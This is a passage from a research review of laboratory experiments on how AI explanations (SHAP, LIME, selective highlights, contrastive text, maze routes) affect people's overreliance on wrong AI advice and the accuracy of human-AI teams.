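Zhang and colleagues did not analyse how often people accepted right advice, so their results do not show whether discernment improved. The highlights may have helped people spot errors, or may have made them more sceptical of all advice. The difference matters for team accuracy. With an AI that is right in 73.7% of cases, a fall of 10 points in the acceptance of wrong advice adds at most 2.6 points to accuracy. The gain could be smaller because there are five answers to choose from, and someone who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer. A fall of only 3.6 points in the acceptance of right advice would cancel even the maximum gain.

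### Highlights compared with similar examples

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) measured how people responded to both right and wrong advice. Their 274 participants, mostly psychology students and crowd workers, identified birds in 12 photographs using a reference picture for each species. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 photographs (58%), about as often as people in the pilot.

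One group saw only the AI's answer, without a confidence score. Another saw SHAP highlights on the parts of the photograph that most influenced the answer. A third saw an example-based explanation, which showed the two training pictures that the AI treated as most similar to the photograph. The last group saw those two pictures with SHAP highlights on them.

| Display | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | Right first answers abandoned after wrong advice | Accuracy of first and final answers |
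|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 41.1% | 11.2% | 59.7%, 66.9% |
| SHAP highlights | 33.1% | 16.3% | 61.4%, 65.5% |
| Similar pictures | 49.0% | 20.7% | 58.1%, 65.4% |
| Similar pictures with highlights | 50.4% | 27.3% | 57.8%, 63.4% |

People with SHAP highlights followed right advice less often and wrong advice more often than people who saw only the recommendation, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. The two displays that included similar pictures led people to correct more of their wrong answers than SHAP highlights did (by 0.3 to 32.9 points, 99% confidence interval), but also to abandon more of their right answers than the recommendation alone did (by 1.0 to 24.6 points, 95% confidence interval).

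The team-accuracy formula needs acceptance rates over all cases, and these percentages cover only cases where the first answer and the advice differed. A version for first answers is

gain in accuracy = (1 − h)·p·c − h·(1 − p)·w

where h is the accuracy of the first answers, c the share of wrong answers corrected and w the share of right answers abandoned. It assumes that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's. In the order of the table, it predicts gains of 6.9, 3.3, 7.0 and 5.8 points. The observed gains were 7.2, 4.1, 7.3 and 5.5, so the formula fits well.

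Similar net gains can come from different behaviour. With the recommendation alone, participants gained 9.7 points from corrected errors and lost 2.8 from new ones. With similar pictures, they gained 12.0 and lost 5.0. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had responded in the same way, the net gain would have been larger with the pictures (14.0 points) than with the recommendation alone (11.9). At 50%, it would have been slightly smaller with the pictures (4.3 against 4.9).

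Casolin and colleagues then hid the AI's answer and asked participants to guess it from the explanation. When the AI was wrong, people with good example pictures guessed its answer 34 points more often than people with good highlights. They understood better what the AI took the bird for, but this did not help them reject its mistakes in the main task. Two pictures that closely match a wrong answer may also make it more convincing.

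### Clarity and trust

A feature-importance explanation could help people notice the AI's errors but also make them trust it more, and these effects could partly cancel out. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for such opposing effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). They asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000. The AI was 98% accurate on ordinary data, so the team altered the inputs until it was wrong in half the cases. After giving a first answer, 98 participants saw only the AI's recommendation, while 102 also saw a SHAP explanation, limited to a few features to avoid overloading them.

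Over 12 cars, the average participant corrected 0.60 wrong answers after right advice and abandoned 1.00 right answers after wrong advice. The AI's advice left each person with about 0.4 fewer correct decisions, which lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. The correlations that Matschak and colleagues report imply that participants who saw SHAP explanations made 0.08 more helpful changes than the others and 0.29 more harmful ones. If both groups' first answers were equally accurate, that is a further loss of 1.8 points. But with 200 participants, chance could easily produce differences of this size. Acceptance of both right and wrong advice was slightly higher with SHAP, but neither increase is distinguishable from zero.

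The opposing effects appear in the questionnaire that participants completed afterwards, which asked how clear they found the AI's reasoning, how competent they thought the AI was (the measure of trust), and how far they held it responsible for the outcome. People who saw SHAP found the reasoning somewhat clearer. With trust and attributed responsibility held constant, greater clarity went with fewer harmful changes (a path coefficient of −0.26). But clarity also went with more trust and more attributed responsibility, which linked it to more harmful changes (0.21 through trust and 0.22 through responsibility). The net association was 0.17 for both harmful and helpful changes. People who found the AI clearer thus followed it more whether it was right or wrong, which looks more like deference than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

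This experiment randomized only the display. People who found the AI clear may differ in other ways from people who did not, so the questionnaire results do not establish that clarity, trust or responsibility changed decisions. The protective effect of clarity is especially uncertain because clarity and trust were closely correlated (0.77), and without the adjustment for trust and responsibility, people who found the AI clearer made harmful changes slightly more often.

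### Wrong reasons for right advice

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence, by comparing correct and incorrect explanations of the same accurate advice. The explanations were written reasons, not feature-importance displays. The 160 participants, 40 in each group, classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's recommendation, and two saw the recommendation with an explanation of up to three sentences by GPT-4o, a language model. The incorrect explanations mentioned features that were visible in the picture but described a different style from the one recommended.

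Because all the advice was right, p = 1 and the team-accuracy formula reduces to T = a, so accuracy equals the share of advice that people accepted. People accepted 87.9% of the advice when they saw only the recommendation, 92.5% when it came with a correct explanation, and still 86.0% when the explanation was incorrect and gave a reason that belonged to another style. Without AI, people classified 60.8% of the buildings correctly. The 6.5-point difference between correct and incorrect explanations was statistically detectable, so the content of the explanations mattered, but the difference between incorrect explanations and none was not detectable.

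All the advice in this experiment was correct, so people were right to accept it. The experiment therefore does not show whether correct explanations helped people tell good advice from bad or only made them more likely to accept any advice.

Spitzer and colleagues also removed the AI to test what people had learned. On six new buildings, accuracy was 72.5% after correct explanations, 65.4% after the recommendation alone, 63.3% after incorrect explanations and 51.3% in the group that had never had AI. Accuracy after incorrect explanations was not detectably lower than in any other group, although the researchers describe a "misinformation effect" that damages people's later ability to do the task. There is better evidence that incorrect explanations harmed people's understanding. When asked to describe the three styles, participants who had read incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared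 with 62.4% for those who had seen only the recommendation.

### What the comparisons can show, and why difficulty matters

Random assignment lets these experiments isolate the effect of a display well. Their measurements of overreliance are less certain because each participant sees little wrong advice: 8 of the 50 reviews in each of Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, 5 of 19 biographies, 5 of 12 birds and 6 of 12 cars. Recruiting more people gives a more precise estimate for those five birds, but a single bird with unusually convincing highlights can still shift the average for wrong advice considerably.

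The baselines also differ. Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with a recommendation that included a confidence score, and told participants after each case whether they had been right. In the bird and car experiments, people saw no confidence score and received no feedback, so they had fewer other ways to discover when the AI was unreliable. The participants were also not experienced professionals, so experiments with doctors and analyses that pool many studies have to show how far the results carry over.

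Difficulty is one reason the same kind of explanation can help in one experiment and fail in another, but researchers use the word in two senses. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a harder maze took more work but still had one clear solution, so an explanation could save more effort. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a biography was hard because several professions seemed plausible, though it took no longer to read than an easy one. Highlighting the word "patients" does not help someone decide between a physician and a surgeon, since it fits both.

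A person who already knows the answer can use highlights as a check. If the AI calls someone a teacher because of the word "school", but the biography plainly describes a surgeon who trained at a medical school, that person can see the mistake at once from the highlight. Someone who is unsure has nothing to compare the highlight with and may take it as support for the AI's answer. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation has to let people verify the answer. So feature importance helps most with decisions that people could have made well alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest using it where people supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation.

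The exception in Bansal and colleagues' results is consistent with this. Explanations reduced overreliance on book reviews, where most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that most unaided people judged correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest instead that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these two reasons because everyone received feedback.

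An experiment's average result therefore depends partly on which of the AI's errors the researchers include. Under Zhang and colleagues' model, the same highlights would reduce overreliance on errors where nearly everyone knows the right answer, and slightly increase it on errors where fewer than 60% of people agree on what it is. A set with equal numbers of both could show no average effect.

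## Laboratory experiments: showing fewer or better-chosen features

SHAP and LIME displays did little to improve people's discernment in the experiments above, possibly because they showed too much at once. Someone looking at eleven bars or ten coloured words may not notice the one that matters. If so, showing fewer features, or making the important ones stand out, could help people catch bad advice.

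An early study gives some reason to doubt the value of showing less. *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) examined the soundness of explanations (whether they contain nothing but the truth about a system) and their completeness (whether they contain the whole truth). Completeness mattered more for how well people understood the system. Certain kinds of additional information improved their understanding and made the explanations seem more worth the effort of reading.

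Kulesza and colleagues focused on users who correct a system's mistakes and therefore need to know how it works. A loan officer, by contrast, mainly needs to know whether a particular recommendation is right. The bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues showed that understanding the AI better does not always help with that.

How people receive detail may matter as much as the amount. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* tested explanations of an AI's training data and found that detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than summaries. People who could open the detail step by step took in more of it, but reported about as much mental effort as people who read summaries.

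### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied the number of features directly, in a series of four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a simple pricing model. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

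price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version used six more features, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants could see the calculation (a visible model), while others saw only the prediction (a hidden model). With one exception, the team used apartments for which both versions gave the same price after rounding, so only the presentation of the advice differed. Everyone also saw all eight facts about each apartment, so the two-feature version didn't hide any facts that could have exposed an error.

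In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. A control group worked without a model.

People who saw the two-feature calculation were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but this did not lead them to use the predictions better. On the ten ordinary apartments, their estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people with the hidden eight-feature model, although both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model. The two-feature group reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not recur in the next experiment.

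To see whether people would catch a large error, the team ended with an apartment that it had made up, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at

$350,000 × 3 + $1,000 × 726 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The same apartment with one bathroom would come to $816,000. Both versions of the model add the full value of each bathroom even when there is only one bedroom, so they greatly overestimate the price. People who were shown the model could see the reason for this error, yet they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people whose model was hidden.

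A second experiment, with all prices cut to a tenth, had the same main results. In both experiments, people who saw the full eight-feature calculation were also the least accurate on ordinary apartments and the worst at guessing the model's predictions. This is the best evidence in the series for showing less, but the team had not planned to test for this pattern.

The evidence is less clear on whether fewer features help people catch errors. For the three-bathroom apartment, the number of features affected how far people deviated from the model's prediction in the second and third experiments, but had no detectable effect in the first. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not consider the effect strong and dropped the eight-feature model from their last experiment.

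In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before hearing about any model, then saw the predictions and revised their estimates. The weight they gave the predictions did not detectably differ between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. But seeing the calculation no longer did harm, as people with visible and hidden models corrected the inflated prediction about equally well. Perhaps people who had already thought about the apartment had noticed its odd layout before the model's numbers could distract them.

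In a pilot for this experiment, people gave a first estimate for each apartment just before they saw the model's prediction. Unexpectedly, those with the visible two-feature model gave first estimates that were closer to its predictions, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. A short, memorable explanation can thus change a person's own judgement. That may be useful if the formula is good, but the person's first estimate is then no longer an independent check on the AI.

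In the last experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a warning on two apartments that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the model's calculation stayed closer to the inflated predictions than people who didn't, as before. With the warning, people moved further from those predictions, and showing the calculation no longer did detectable harm.

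The two-feature formula does not include the number of bedrooms, so an explanation limited to what the model used could not have pointed to the problem. The warning pointed to it by drawing attention to a fact already on the screen. But both apartments with a warning had predictions that were far too high, so the experiment does not show whether a warning would also have led people away from a good prediction. A real system would also need a way to recognise unusual cases, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model for this.

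The two-feature model actually used only two features, so this comparison differs somewhat from one between a long and a short explanation of the same AI. People who saw the two-feature model had no hidden factors to worry about, though some may have distrusted it because it left out most of the facts in front of them.

### Greying out irrelevant words

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started from a full explanation and played down the parts that readers would consider irrelevant. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was a language model trained on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right on 85.2% of new reviews. LIME picked the ten words that most influenced each prediction, and the display coloured them blue if they counted towards "positive" and red if towards "negative". Some of these words, such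 as "this" and "to", have nothing to do with whether someone liked a film.

To find out what readers considered relevant, the team showed them ten sample reviews. Some participants wrote down the words that mattered for judging each review. Others saw the words LIME had picked and agreed or disagreed with each one. The team then trained a small statistical model on these answers. The model represented each word by a list of numbers capturing its meaning, so it could also estimate the relevance of words nobody had rated. In new reviews, the display greyed out any LIME word that the small model classed as irrelevant. The word stayed readable, and people could still see that the AI had used it.

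In the first study, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews, half of which the AI got wrong. People in the two selective groups saw explanations fitted to their own answers, while a control group saw the ordinary LIME colours. Neither selective display detectably changed accuracy or overreliance. If anything, people who had written their own words did worse than the control group. They had supplied only about 11 different words each, compared with 52 in the group that rated LIME's words, and the most common ones were all praise, such as "masterpiece" and "amazing". With so few words to learn from, the small model sometimes greyed out useful ones, including "best".

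Both selective groups rated the AI as more useful than the control group did and felt they understood it better. They also found the task more mentally demanding, probably because they had the extra work of rating or listing words.

The second study, with 161 people, removed that work. The team took the majority view from the people who had agreed or disagreed with LIME's words, and used it to train one small model for everybody. The team also gave some participants a random selection of reviews instead of the fixed 20, and the advice was still wrong on half of them. For these participants, greying out the irrelevant words raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5%.

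Lai and colleagues do not give the acceptance of right advice, but it follows from their other figures. Because half the advice was right, reliance is the average of the two acceptance rates. Reliance was 69.0% with the ordinary colours and 63.3% with the selective ones, so acceptance of right advice was

2 × 69.0 − 44.4 = 93.6% with the ordinary colours

2 × 63.3 − 31.5 = 95.1% with the selective colours

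Discernment therefore rose from 49 to 64 points. Participants accepted slightly more of the correct advice and rejected much more of the wrong advice, whereas a display that only made the AI look less impressive would have lowered both acceptance rates. With the AI's normal accuracy of 85.2%, the same acceptance rates would raise team accuracy from 88.0% to 91.2%, a gain of about 3 points instead of 7, because there would be fewer errors to catch.

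A count of the coloured words suggests how this worked. When the AI was wrong, 35.9% of the coloured words supported the correct answer in the ordinary display, compared with 43.5% in the selective display. When the AI was right, the share hardly changed (77.7% and 79.2%). Greying out words like "this" thus removed false support for the AI's mistakes and left the good evidence in place. But when the AI was wrong, most of the coloured words in the selective display still supported the wrong answer, so people could not have found the right one just by counting.

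The result is encouraging but fragile. Each group had only about 40 people, and the selective display did not improve decisions among other participants in the same study, who judged the original fixed set of 20 reviews. In the first study, most mistakes involved just two of those reviews. The random selections are a better guide to the display's average effect because they drew on all of the roughly 74 AI errors in the 500 test reviews, while the fixed set contained only ten. But the difference between the two results also means that the benefit depends on which errors people see.

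The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answer alone. It shows that selective colours can work better than ordinary ones, but we can't tell from it whether they work better than showing only the answer.

People in the second study again felt that they understood the AI better with the selective display, but they did not find it more useful. Lai and colleagues conclude that usefulness ratings rose in the first study because people had a say in the explanations. Perceived usefulness was therefore a poor guide to decision quality, since decisions improved only in the second study.

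### Highlighting what people have not used

The ILIV-SHAP display from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* follows nearly the opposite rule. It marks the features that give the AI's prediction information missing from people's own decisions. The method builds on the ideal decision-maker from the information account. With R again standing for the best average result attainable from the information in brackets,

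complementary information value of a signal = R(own decisions, signal) − R(own decisions)

Suppose loan officers, working without AI, approve 60 of 100 applicants and reject 40. Twelve of the approved applicants will default, and 30 of the rejected ones would have defaulted. Someone who knew only these decisions could do no better than copy them, which gives 48 + 30 = 78 correct answers.

A note of recent late payments can serve as an additional signal. Ten of the 60 approved applicants have one, and 8 of those 10 will default. Someone who knew both the officers' decisions and the note would reject these 10 and approve the other 50, of whom 46 will repay. That gives 8 + 46 = 54 correct decisions among the 60 instead of 48. If the note would not change any decisions about the rejected applicants, its complementary value is 6 more correct decisions per 100 applicants.

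High credit use might predict default just as well but have no complementary value if officers already reject everyone who has it. The measure depends on how people currently make decisions, so a feature can lose its complementary value once they learn to use it.

ILIV-SHAP scores the features of a single case in four steps:

1. Start with no features and add them one at a time. At each point, calculate the prediction one would expect from the AI given only the features added so far.
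2. Imagine the ideal decision-maker, who already knows people's own decisions, acting on this incomplete prediction in cases where the AI's full prediction is the one at hand. Calculate how much better the results are, on average, than without any prediction.
3. Record how much that value changes when the feature in question is added.
4. Average these changes over all the orders in which the features could be added.

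Ordinary SHAP averages over the same orders but measures how much each feature changes the prediction itself. The rejected applicant's high credit use would have the longest SHAP bar, but its ILIV-SHAP score could be close to zero if officers' decisions already reflected it. The late payment could have a high ILIV-SHAP score.

The researchers tested the display with 421 people who estimated house prices in Ames, Iowa. Each person estimated the prices of 12 houses alone and then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus. Six features described each house. Participants could understand four of them: the year of construction, the living area, the garage capacity and the number of fireplaces. The researchers disguised the other two, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values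 so that people could not use them.

One AI used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand. The team added noise to the six-feature AI's data, which kept the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The six-feature AI could improve people's own estimates more, with a complementary value of 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the four-feature AI.

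Participants saw the AI's prediction alone, with a table of SHAP values, or with the same table plus coloured highlights on features whose ILIV-SHAP score passed a threshold. The team calculated these scores using estimates it had collected earlier from other people. A caption said that the highlighted features gave the AI a significant amount of "human-complementary information". The table gives the average reduction in error from the first estimate to the second, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

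| Display | Six-feature AI | Four-feature AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) |
| SHAP | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) |
| SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |

With the six-feature AI, the highlights improved estimates by about one point more than either alternative ($1,500 on a $150,000 house), and both differences were statistically significant. Plain SHAP did no better than the prediction alone, as in most of the earlier experiments.

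With the four-feature AI, the advice was about one point less helpful with highlights than with the prediction alone. The researchers did not test this difference, but the two intervals do not overlap. The simple average of the two AIs is 6.1 points whether people saw highlights, SHAP or the prediction alone. Highlighting helped when the AI had information that people lacked, but seems to have done harm when it had little such information. In that case, the highlights fell on features that people had already considered, and the caption may have led them to count those features twice.

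With SHAP or no explanation, people improved slightly more with the four-feature AI than with the six-feature AI, although the four-feature AI had less information to add. The six-feature AI's additional information led to better estimates only when people saw the highlights.

It is unclear how they did this. People could not interpret "Feature X", so a highlight on it could not help them check the AI's reasoning. Final estimates in the highlight group were, on average, 30% of the sale price away from the AI's, compared with 21% for SHAP and 23% for no explanation. This is some evidence against the idea that people treated the highlight as a sign to move closer to the AI's price when they saw it, but the averages are a rough guide because a few extreme estimates inflated them. The paper does not report results separately for good and bad AI prices, so it cannot show whether people became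 better at distinguishing them.

The researchers point out that they built the missing information into the task by disguising certain features, so they knew which ones people could not read. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work when there is a clear information gap. In ordinary loan files or medical records, the gap may be smaller and harder to estimate.

### Explaining only the difference

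A designer can also leave out every feature that the AI's answer shares with the user's likely answer. Suppose an AI recommends medication A and a doctor was considering medication B. Both treat the symptoms, so the doctor gains little from reading that A treats them. The difference might be that A interacts less with the patient's other drugs.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built explanations of this kind for a task in which people chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates.

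The system first predicted the answer that a layperson would probably give, using a model fitted to choices people had made without AI. For Natalie, the prediction was resistance training. The system then scored resistance training and pilates on intensity, goals and preferences, using weights learned from an expert in human movement, and dropped any part on which the two scored the same. A language model turned the remaining differences into a short text, which said that many people would choose resistance training but that pilates does more for flexibility. The ordinary explanation, which the paper calls unilateral, covered pilates's intensity, goals and setting without mentioning an alternative.

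After exclusions, 628 people took part. They solved five problems alone, then 14 with AI, then another five alone. A control group solved the middle 14 without AI. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. One group saw contrastive explanations that compared the AI's choice with a randomly chosen alternative. In another group, participants first chose an exercise themselves, then saw an explanation comparing their choice with the AI's.

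| Display | Accuracy with AI | Overreliance | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrastive, predicted alternative | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrastive, random alternative | not stated | 54% | 41% |
| Contrastive, after the person's own choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

The contrastive explanations did not improve decisions made with the AI. The differences in accuracy and overreliance could be due to chance, and every group was much less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who had its advice were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it on the same problems. Together with the AI groups' average accuracy of 56%, this means that people accepted about 73% of the right advice, not much more than the 58% of the wrong advice they accepted.

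Buçinca and colleagues suspect that their choice of errors worked against the method. When they wanted the AI to be wrong, they had it recommend the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose, and the explanation compared this with the next most likely wrong choice. People therefore read an argument for one wrong answer over a worse one, with no mention of the right answer. If the explanation had compared the recommendation with the right answer, people might have noticed the mistake.

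The same choice makes the overreliance figures harder to interpret, because the wrong recommendation was always a popular answer and some participants would have chosen it without any AI. Most groups did not answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the 58% includes both people the AI misled and people who made the same mistake on their own.

The contrastive explanations did help people learn. When people later solved problems without AI, those who had seen the predicted alternative answered 47% correctly, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations, after adjusting for performance on the first five problems. The difference, 0.4 of a problem out of five, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who had seen ordinary explanations did not do detectably better than those who had had no AI.

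Explanations with a random alternative had the same layout and the same kind of deletion, but people who saw them scored only 41%, close to the score with the ordinary explanation. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing an alternative that people would actually consider, rather than from the format, although the difference between 47% and 41% was only marginally significant. People who chose first, and so received an explanation that addressed their real answer, scored 43%. They also felt less competent and less free in their decisions than people who saw the predicted alternative from the start.

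Learning the task may later help people judge the AI's reasons and catch its errors, since highlights in the biographies experiment helped people catch errors mainly where they could have decided well alone. But the last five problems came without advice and immediately after the training, so the experiment did not test whether people would reject more wrong advice or remember what they learned. The benefit also differed between people. After the contrastive explanations with a predicted alternative, those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking reached 52%, and those who scored low reached 42%.

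### Deletion, emphasis and the choice of features

The experiments differ in how they handled the less important features and in whether their results show what happened when the AI's advice was wrong.

| Design | Treatment of the other features | Compared with | Separate results for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature pricing model | The model did not use them, but their values stayed on screen | Eight-feature model, with the calculation visible or hidden | Yes, for one or two unusual apartments per experiment |
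| Selective word colours | Emphasis: greyed out but readable | All ten LIME words in colour | Yes |
| ILIV-SHAP highlights | Emphasis: left in the SHAP table without a highlight | SHAP table, prediction only | No |
| Contrastive explanations | Deletion, and the addition of an alternative answer | Ordinary written explanation, no AI | Yes |

Missing content cannot explain the results with greyed-out words or highlighted features. The results with contrastive explanations are harder to interpret because those explanations both shortened the text and added a second answer.

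None of these experiments compared emphasizing a set of chosen features with deleting all the others, so we cannot tell from them how often deletion hides the clue to an error, as in the example of the clerk who typed 11 loans instead of one. (Partial solutions and source excerpts also leave things out, but they give the reader something to complete or check.) Until someone runs that comparison, emphasis is the safer choice when the screen has room, although the highlights for the four-feature AI indicate that it can also do harm.

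The rule for choosing features may matter more than their number. Lai and colleagues kept the words that readers consider relevant, while ILIV-SHAP marks information that readers have not used, and the two rules can select entirely different features. Hardly anyone would have called "Feature X" relevant to the price of a house, because its name meant nothing to them. A display that greyed out features people considered irrelevant would probably have greyed out Feature X, which was what the six-feature AI had to add.

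Which rule works better probably depends on whether the person or the AI has better information. The film-review AI had learned from only 200 examples, and its users were native English speakers who could judge most reviews without help, so filtering by what they considered relevant removed much of the AI's noise. In the house-price task, the six-feature AI had data that its users could not read, and the same filtering would have removed its advantage.

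In principle, ILIV-SHAP should also remove noise, such as the word "this" in a review, which does not help anyone predict whether the review is positive. But the method requires past cases with both people's own decisions and the correct answers. A bank has only some of this data, because it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

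## Laboratory experiments: showing part of the reasoning or only the evidence

Feature bars and highlighted words show what counted towards an AI's answer, but they can't prove that the answer is right. People can check some answers more directly by retracing the AI's steps or reading the documents it used. Showing people these steps or documents should help more when checking them takes less effort.

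### Following a route through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 crowd workers, who had to work out which of a maze's four possible exits was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot (83.5%). The mazes were 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard).

Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, without a confidence score. Others also saw the AI's route as a coloured line on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line to the end would catch the error but would still have to find the true exit themselves. Everybody first practised with feedback and saw some wrong suggestions, then did the test mazes without feedback.

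In the first experiment, with 340 people, the coloured route had no detectable effect on overreliance in easy or medium mazes but clearly reduced it in hard ones. In an unplanned analysis, people shown the route were also more accurate overall in the hard mazes.

In the second experiment, another 170 people saw the route written in words beside the maze ("left, left, up, right, down" and so on). Like the coloured line, the words included the step through the wall when the AI was wrong. Yet these people accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

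The table gives the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in the first situation divided by the odds in the second. (It treats the published estimates as log-odds. The paper calls its model linear, but some of the estimates are far too large to be differences in percentages.)

| Mazes | Comparison | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Suggestion only, coloured route | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
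| Medium | Suggestion only, coloured route | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| Hard | Suggestion only, coloured route | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |
| Medium | Written route, coloured route | 5.1 (1.7 to 16.1) |
| Hard | Written route, coloured route | 5.1 (2.0 to 13.1) |
| Hard, with bonuses | Suggestion only, coloured route | 11.8 (5.6 to 28.8) |
| Hard, with bonuses | 1 cent per correct maze, 50 cents per correct maze | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |

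A ratio of 5.7 means that someone who would accept a wrong suggestion 60% of the time without the route would accept one about 21% of the time with it.

The coloured line worked because people only had to look for one place where it crossed a wall, instead of searching 2,500 squares. They could also check the written route, but this was slow because they had to keep their place in the list and on the maze at the same time. The same reasoning can therefore help or fail depending only on its layout. However, this comparison is weakened by the lack of random assignment, since the team recruited the written-route group separately and compared it with participants from the first experiment.

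The result for easy mazes is less informative than Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest. They predicted that the route would make no difference there, and they count the prediction as confirmed. But the interval runs from a fifth to almost nine, so the route could have helped or harmed considerably. The interval is probably this wide because people seldom accepted wrong suggestions in easy mazes, which left few errors to compare.

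### Routes that stop at the error

A third, exploratory experiment examined how much of the route a person needs by adding two displays for hard mazes. In one, which 16 people saw, the line stopped where the AI had gone through a wall. In the other, which 15 people saw, it continued past the wall in blue.

Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group was too small to estimate the rate precisely. If one person in ten would accept at least one wrong suggestion, a group of 15 would still contain no such person about 21% of the time. People who saw the line that stopped accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggestion, but they did not do detectably better or worse than people who saw the complete line.

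Both displays require a program that can detect where the AI went wrong, and such a program could withdraw the suggestion instead of marking it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people behave than about how to design a usable display. People reject the advice when an error is obvious, so at least some overreliance comes from not noticing errors rather than from a general wish to obey the AI.

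The line that stopped at the wall was the shortest of the three, and it did no detectable harm. But the designers had ended it at the error, so the stopping point itself revealed the problem. A line shortened to save space could leave the error out. Suppose a wrong route has 100 steps, one of which goes through a wall, and this step is equally likely to be anywhere on the route. If the display leaves out the last ten steps, a careful reader will find the error in the visible part in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, everything on the screen is correct. The reader then has to trace the rest alone and discover that there is no way through, or assume that the rest is fine and accept wrong advice.

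If the display leaves out half the route, the visible part contains the error in only half of the cases. Fok and Weld's expectation that a nearly complete route would still help is therefore plausible, but it does not extend to displays that show much less of the route, because the reader then has to do more searching.

### What a check is worth to people

The fourth maze experiment varied the reward. In hard mazes, 114 people earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers paid more. This result fits the checking hypothesis better than the cue hypothesis. But the fiftyfold increase in pay seems to have reduced overreliance less than the coloured line did, with odds ratios of 2.5 and 11.8, respectively. The comparison is rough because each participant worked at both rates of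 pay but saw only one display.

The fifth experiment measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They chose between solving a maze without the explanation for 100 credits and solving it with the explanation for fewer credits, starting at 50. The next offer fell to 25 if they took the explanation and rose to 75 if they refused it. After five such choices, the offer was close to the amount at which they valued both options equally.

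Participants recognised which display saved them work and valued it more. In medium mazes, they gave up 18.6 credits more for the coloured route than for the written one (95% interval 9.5 to 27.8), or nearly 2 cents per maze at 10 cents per 100 credits. They also gave up 17 credits more for the coloured route in medium mazes than in easy ones, but this comparison is harder to interpret because a credit was worth half as much in the easy mazes.

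Mazes suit this kind of explanation unusually well. Before using them, the team began two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text and an AI highlighted the passage containing its answer. The easier version had one paragraph of text and the harder version had five. The team saw no sign of a large effect and stopped early, without reporting figures. In one of these studies, at least 17 of the 57 people who did the harder version without highlights wrote that they had skimmed or searched the text. Five paragraphs are quick to skim, so a highlight would have saved them little time. A two-page loan file may be closer to five paragraphs of Wikipedia than to a large maze.

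### Making people think first

An explanation can be easy to check and still fail because people don't examine it carefully. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general opinion of how good the AI is. As a remedy, they borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine. These are steps, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that interrupt a quick judgement.

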